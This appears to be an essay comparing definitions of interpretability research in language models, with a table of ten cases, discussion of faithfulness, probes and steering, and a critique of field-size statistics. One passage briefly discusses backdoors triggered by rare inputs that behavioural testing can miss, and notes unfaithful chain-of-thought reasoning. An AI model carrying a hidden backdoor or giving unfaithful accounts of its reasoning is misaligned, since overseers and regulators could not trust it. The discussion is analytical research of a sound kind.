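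Two recent proposals address what interpretability research should achieve. According to Orgad and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues (2025) recommend a "pragmatic" approach, in which researchers try to solve specific problems rather than only reverse-engineer models. They use proxy tasks, measurable stand-ins for the real problem, to find out quickly whether a method helps. Orgad and colleagues want researchers to judge interpretability by whether it is actionable, meaning that its insights about a model lead people to do something they would not otherwise have done, for a purpose outside interpretability. They define the field itself loosely, requiring only that a study aim to explain or analyse a model. This is close to the 2024 definition, and Marius Mosbach and Mor Geva worked on both papers.

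### Ten cases

The table considers each case in its simplest form. The ablation compares training runs with and without a data filter, and shows only that the filter raised scores. Nobody has checked the saliency map or the written reasoning against the model. The alarm is a probe that warns of wrong answers, and nobody knows why it works. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to make it more polite.

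"Maybe" means that the verdict depends on the study's aim or on further evidence. The last column combines the pragmatic and actionable views, so a study gets a "yes" there only if it aims to explain or analyse a model and also leads to something useful. These authors have ruled on only a few of the cases, so most of the verdicts are inferences from their wording.

| Case | Mechanisms behind behaviour (Michaelov) | Transparency or post-hoc explanation (Lipton) | Terms a human understands (Doshi-Velez and Kim) | Deeper understanding (Mosbach) | Useful outside the field (Nanda, Orgad) |
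|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | No | No | No | Maybe | No |
| Data-filtering ablation | Yes | No | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe |
| Power law fitted to the loss | Yes | No | No | Yes | Maybe |
| Factor analysis of scores | Yes | No | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |
| Saliency map | Maybe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Maybe |
| Written chain of thought, read as an explanation | No | Yes | Yes | Maybe | Maybe |
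| Probe used as an alarm | Maybe | No | No | No | Yes |
| Steering vector | Maybe | No | No | Maybe | Maybe |
| Model built to be interpretable | No | Yes | Yes | Maybe | Yes |
| Proof of what transformers can compute | Maybe | No | No | Yes | No |

No case gets the same result in every column. Saphra and Wiegreffe's narrow sense of "mechanistic" requires causal evidence from inside the network, so it would exclude nearly all of the cases as described.

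The steering vector gets only a "maybe" for usefulness because simpler methods may work better. Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often beat interpretability methods at steering language models. They want researchers to compare interpretability methods with these simpler alternatives as well as with each other.

### A cause in the training data

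Penedo and colleagues' test of an educational filter counts as interpretability under Michaelov and colleagues' definition but fits neither of Lipton's categories. Both categories apply to a finished model, and the test compared two models without showing how either works or why it gave a particular answer.

This split comes from a disagreement about what needs explaining. Someone who asks why one model knows more science than another may accept the answer that it was trained on more educational pages. That answer doesn't help someone who wants to know why a model chose B on question 12. The definitions split in much the same way over the fitted power law and the factor analysis, because these are also about differences between models.

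Orgad and colleagues lean towards the broader view. They hope that interpretability will link choices of data, architecture and training method to their effects on behaviour, so that developers can rely less on trial and error. A filtering experiment establishes such a link, but by trial and error. An explanation of why the filter helped could also let developers predict the effects of untried filters.

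### Readable reasoning that may be false

Moshkovitz and colleagues list chain-of-thought text among the methods of post-hoc explanation. This text easily meets Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition because it is in plain English. But the definition has a gap, since an explanation can be understandable and still wrong, as Narayanan and Kapoor found with GPT-4's written reasoning about prime numbers.

For this reason, Moshkovitz and colleagues require faithfulness in most cases, meaning that an explanation has to match the model behaviour it is supposed to describe. They allow exceptions, such as when a user only wants to know whether to rely on an answer. They also note that researchers have proposed several incompatible notions of faithfulness for written reasoning, so the same text can pass one test and fail another.

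Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Five said they had not tested whether their explanations were correct but trusted them because they matched expectations, and another three had not tested them and were unsure. The sample is small and self-selected, but a definition based on human understanding does nothing to reduce the risk of trusting an explanation because it fits what one already believed.

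Faithful explanations can also be unhelpful. A saliency map may correctly mark a lesion that the radiologist had already found on a mammogram, without helping with the diagnosis. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision. It can be exactly right, but a loan applicant cannot act on it if the change is being younger.

Under Michaelov and colleagues' definition, written reasoning is part of the model's output, and recording it is evaluation. The reasoning can become evidence about mechanisms if a researcher tests it, for example by editing one step and checking whether the final answer changes.

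### An alarm that nobody can explain

A company might train a probe on a model's activations to predict when an answer will be wrong, and send the question to a person whenever the probe predicts an error. Orgad and colleagues count detecting errors from internal representations among interpretability's practical uses. To illustrate the potential benefit, they cite a 2024 system that used uncertainty to decide where to send each question and matched GPT-4's performance at up to 98% lower cost.

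The alarm itself explains nothing, so it fails the definitions based on transparency, human understanding and deeper understanding. It meets only part of Michaelov and colleagues' definition. Probing is on their list of methods, but they also require an attempt to understand mechanisms, and this company only wants to catch mistakes. Judging the study by its results gives a clearer answer, which is that it explains very little. The alarm's success shows that the activations contain some trace of a coming error, but it doesn't favour any particular account of what goes wrong.

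Not knowing why the alarm works also leaves a company unable to predict some of its failures. The probe may have learned only that long questions are usually hard. If so, the alarm will fire constantly when customers start sending long, easy questions, and it will miss short, hard ones. Orgad and colleagues' own criteria partly address this problem by requiring checks on whether a result holds across different inputs, models and random seeds. Passing such tests is good evidence that the alarm will keep working under the conditions tested, but those conditions may not include the kinds of questions customers send next year.

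### Models built to be read

Moshkovitz and colleagues use "interpretable" for models whose decision logic is explicit by design and simple enough for a person to follow. They call post-hoc methods "explainability". Cynthia Rudin, one of the group, argued in 2019 that researchers should stop explaining opaque models after the fact and build interpretable ones instead. Under these definitions, research on probes and circuits counts as explainability.

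Michaelov and colleagues' definition, though broad in other cases, does not obviously cover a model designed to be interpretable, because building one is not an investigation of why an existing model behaves as it does. The omission matters less for language models than for medical risk scores, for example, because Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that language models have no known interpretable-by-design form. Guide Labs' 8-billion-parameter model is an attempt to provide one. If such attempts succeed, a definition that excludes them will look odd, since their developers will have made the mechanism available without anyone having to discover it.

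### The case for a broad definition

Advocates of a broad definition can argue that behaviour has causes in training as well as inside the network, and that a field devoted to explaining behaviour should study both. The claim about causes is well supported. Researchers have changed which grammatical rules a model learns by changing the syntax of its training text. Finding a cause can also help explain a behaviour without a full account of the steps in between.

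A second argument is that different kinds of evidence correct one another. A proof can eliminate a mechanism that a behavioural test leaves open. Barez and colleagues include Minsky and Papert's 1969 work on what particular network architectures can represent in their history of interpretability, as an early attempt to classify what neural networks can and cannot compute. A small example shows how such a result constrains explanations. Take a single unit that outputs 1 when

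*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* > 0

and 0 otherwise. To compute XOR, it would have to satisfy four conditions:

- *b* ≤ 0, so that inputs 0 and 0 give 0;
- *w*₁ + *b* > 0, so that 1 and 0 give 1;
- *w*₂ + *b* > 0, so that 0 and 1 give 1;
- *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* ≤ 0, so that 1 and 1 give 0.

Adding the two middle conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0. Since *b* is not positive, *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* is also greater than 0, which contradicts the last condition. So no training run can produce a single unit of this kind that computes XOR. If a network does compute XOR, we can rule out any explanation that credits one such unit acting directly on the inputs without examining the network's internals.

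Behavioural tests can also correct claims about a model's internals. Nainani and colleagues found that the indirect-object circuit was incomplete by comparing it with the whole model's behaviour on sentences that repeat both names. But measuring the model's preferences on new sentences is evaluation, which Michaelov and colleagues keep separate from interpretability. Mutual correction is therefore too broad a reason to put two kinds of work under one label, because it would also make evaluation part of interpretability.

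Defenders of a broad definition can reply that evaluation supplies evidence for explanations, whereas a controlled training experiment can itself support one. That is a reasonable limit for the definition. The case for breadth then depends on the causes of behaviour, and the usefulness of combining evidence adds little to it.

A broad definition may also help fill a gap in current research. When Mosbach and colleagues asked people in the field what was missing, a quarter of the answers mentioned a big picture or a unified understanding. One respondent wanted less attention to "interesting individual behaviors". Mosbach and colleagues recommend looking for general truths about architectures and behaviour rather than facts about one model. A circuit in GPT-2 small is a fact about one model until someone compares models and training runs to show where else it occurs and what produces it.

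### The case for a narrow definition

Critics of broad definitions say that readers learn nothing from a label that covers all analysis. This is a fair objection to a definition that includes any attempt at deeper understanding, because a careful benchmark study can deepen understanding of a model's limits, so it would count. When a respondent complained that their definition was too broad, Mosbach and colleagues replied that the breadth was deliberate. That breadth suits a study of a whole research community but is little help to a reader who wants to know what a paper has shown.

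The objection is weaker against Michaelov and colleagues, who exclude evaluation and comparison. Readers can still infer from their label that a study is about why a model behaves as it does, though not where the researchers looked for the answer.

A more serious worry is that readers will take a behavioural result for knowledge of a model's internals. Google's own staff made this mistake when they announced that token probabilities meant their model was "no longer a black box". The consequences could be worse in safety work. Suppose a company reports that an "interpretability study" found no sign of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that some rare input triggers. If the researchers only tried many inputs, they may have missed the trigger. A regulator who assumed that they had examined the network would be overconfident. Orgad and colleagues say that verifying the absence of dangerous mechanisms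 remains largely unsolved, even for models with public weights.

None of these papers measured how often readers make this mistake, though specialists probably make it less often than journalists, officials or customers do. A narrower label would still allow a similar mistake. A probe would still count as "interpretability" because it examines internal states, and readers could take its accuracy as proof that the model uses the information it detects. Similarly, the saliency map in the mammogram example depends on the network's gradients but can still leave the decision unexplained.

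Qualifiers such as Michaelov and colleagues' "behavioural" and "mechanistic" deal with the problem more directly. They would have warned the regulator, but they do not fit every case. A training experiment that compares only outputs is behavioural in method, yet it makes a claim about data that ordinary behavioural tests cannot support. Readers learn more from a paper that states its proposed cause and what the researchers changed to test it than from any of the labels.

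### Should interpretability have to be useful?

Orgad and colleagues rate studies on two scales, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely a study specifies an action, from "could inform safety research" to instructions that someone could follow. Validation is how well researchers have tested whether the action works. A proposal to correct a factual error by editing certain weights is concrete, and it becomes validated once someone shows that the edit works and leaves other knowledge intact.

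They complain that the field does not reward this kind of evidence. Researchers can publish a new method without showing any application for it, while reviewers may dismiss an application as mere engineering. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who judged them insufficiently actionable.

Orgad and colleagues also argue that usefulness is evidence of truth. If an insight lets someone change a model in the predicted way, it is less likely to be an artefact of the analysis. A successful prediction does support the account behind it, particularly if other accounts predicted something else, but an intervention can work for the wrong reason. For example, a steering vector may make a model more polite by making it say less. They therefore also ask whether unrelated behaviour stays the same and whether the proposed component explains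 the effect better than alternatives do.

Usefulness alone cannot define the field, because benchmark scores are among the most useful facts about any model, and measuring them is not interpretability research. The field needs another test of what counts as interpretability, and usefulness can then rank the work that passes.

Actionability is also hard to recognise in advance. David Bau argued in 2025 for research driven by curiosity, because nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues' own examples support him. A 2021 paper by Geva and colleagues described MLPs as a kind of memory that stores keys and values. It recommended no particular action, but other researchers later built model-editing methods on the idea. Induction heads influenced the design of Mamba, an architecture that largely does without attention, because earlier models of its type had no comparable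 mechanism for using context. If a study had to be actionable to count as interpretability, neither discovery would have counted until years after publication.

Orgad and colleagues do not go that far. They say exploratory work is essential and not every study needs an immediate use. Moshkovitz and colleagues similarly exempt research whose main goal is scientific understanding, and aim their criticism at methods that promise to help someone. Both papers treat usefulness as a standard for judging research, not a condition for belonging to the field. Some of the people Mosbach and colleagues surveyed, including one who wrote "It's cool! That's enough for me," rejected even that standard.

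Those who do accept it disagree about the purpose. Orgad and colleagues list Nanda and colleagues among the researchers who think safety is the only goal that should count, and say that some critics regard better performance as a hazard because it speeds up the development of systems that people cannot yet control. Orgad and colleagues would count both safety and performance. A finding such as the link between induction heads and Mamba is therefore a success if performance counts, but the critics might consider it harmful.

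### What each definition does to the numbers

Anyone who wants to measure the field has to decide what belongs to it. Mosbach and colleagues studied whether interpretability and analysis research influences the rest of language processing. They built a citation graph of 185,384 papers, starting from those published at two leading conferences, ACL and EMNLP, between 2018 and 2023, and surveyed 138 people in 2024. They reported that interpretability papers at the two conferences rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, the fastest growth of any track that existed throughout that period.

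These counts are based on the tracks authors submitted their work to, not on the definition in the paper. A study of what a model has learned about syntax might go to the syntax track and not be counted. The researchers also included an EMNLP 2023 track called "Language Modeling and Analysis of Language Models", whose title suggests that some of its papers were about building models. Part of the growth may therefore come from how the researchers combined the tracks.

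Most papers in the graph came from elsewhere and had no track, so the researchers trained a classifier to predict one from the title and abstract. It was right for 82 of 105 interpretability papers that survey respondents had suggested (78.1%) and for 488 of 556 papers that the researchers labelled by hand (87.8%). But only 50 of those 556 were interpretability papers, so a classifier that never assigned the interpretability label would have scored 91%.

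The paper gives the classifier's precision on this set as 1.0 and its recall as 0.42. Precision is the share of papers labelled interpretability that really are, and recall is the share of interpretability papers that the classifier finds. These values cannot be right, because a precision of 1.0 would mean that all 68 errors were missed interpretability papers, and the set has only 50 interpretability papers. Swapping the two values fits the counts exactly. The classifier would then have found all 50 and wrongly labelled 68 other papers as interpretability, for a precision of 50/118, or 0.42.

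So the classifier apparently labelled too many papers as interpretability on this test, although the paper describes it as labelling too few. The test was hard because 456 of the papers were included for being strongly influenced by interpretability research, and the classifier may do better on ordinary papers. The main finding, that most citations of interpretability papers come from outside the field, still holds, because labelling too many citing papers as interpretability would make the outside share look smaller than it is. Where the tracks were known, 846 of 2,283 citations came from other interpretability papers, and the remaining 63% came from outside.

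Changing the definition would do more to weaken the claim that interpretability research is influential. Evaluation was a main contribution of 32% of the 50 most-cited interpretability papers. As evidence that the field produces new methods, Mosbach and colleagues point to bias-reduction techniques whose papers cite two datasets for measuring stereotypes. Michaelov and colleagues would probably class such datasets as model evaluation, so under their definition some of the influence would come from evaluation research instead of interpretability.

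The survey has a similar problem. Mosbach and colleagues separated people who work on interpretability from those who do not by using a category called "Science of LMs", which also includes scaling laws, learning theory and emergent capabilities. Someone who only fits scaling laws is therefore counted as working on interpretability, while someone who analyses bias in models may not be, even though the definition shown to respondents lists such analysis as interpretability. This division affects both figures in the survey's finding that 91% of people counted as working on interpretability said the research gave them ideas, compared with 60% of the others.

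Respondents thought the research mattered least for engineering large language models, with 31% calling it unimportant for that purpose. That figure would probably have been lower if the survey had described data-filtering experiments and scaling laws as interpretability, as Michaelov and colleagues do, because developers use both to decide how to train a model.

Moshkovitz and colleagues faced the same problem with 617 papers from six machine-learning conferences. They searched abstracts for "explainability", "explainable", "interpretability" and "interpretable", then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge whether each paper mainly claimed to study the explainability of machine-learning models. They relied on the papers' own claims because, without an agreed definition, they saw no other way to decide. Only about 11% of the papers claimed to define interpretability or explainability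 formally. When they checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand, they agreed with 88%, but with so few checks the true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 96%.

| Who or what was counted | Rule for inclusion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ACL and EMNLP papers listed by track | Submitted to an interpretability track | 477 of 6,994 (6.8%) |
| Survey respondents, 2024 | Chose "Science of LMs" as a research area | 54 of 138 (39%) |
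| ACL 2025 papers | Claimed to study explainability or interpretability | 108 of 1,978 (5.5%) |

The similarity between the two percentages for papers does not show that the field has stayed the same size, because they cover different years and conferences and use rules that select different work. A study that relates loss to model size would enter the ACL 2025 count only if its abstract used one of the four words. A paper about a readable medical classifier could be counted even if it had nothing to do with language models.

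Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey of the six conferences is mainly concerned with post-hoc explanation, but it also picked up a lot of other work. On average, the language model judged 25% of each conference's papers to be mainly about post-hoc explanation and 50% to be mainly about models that are interpretable by construction. Michaelov and colleagues' definition would exclude much of the second group and include studies of training data and scaling that never use the word "interpretability".
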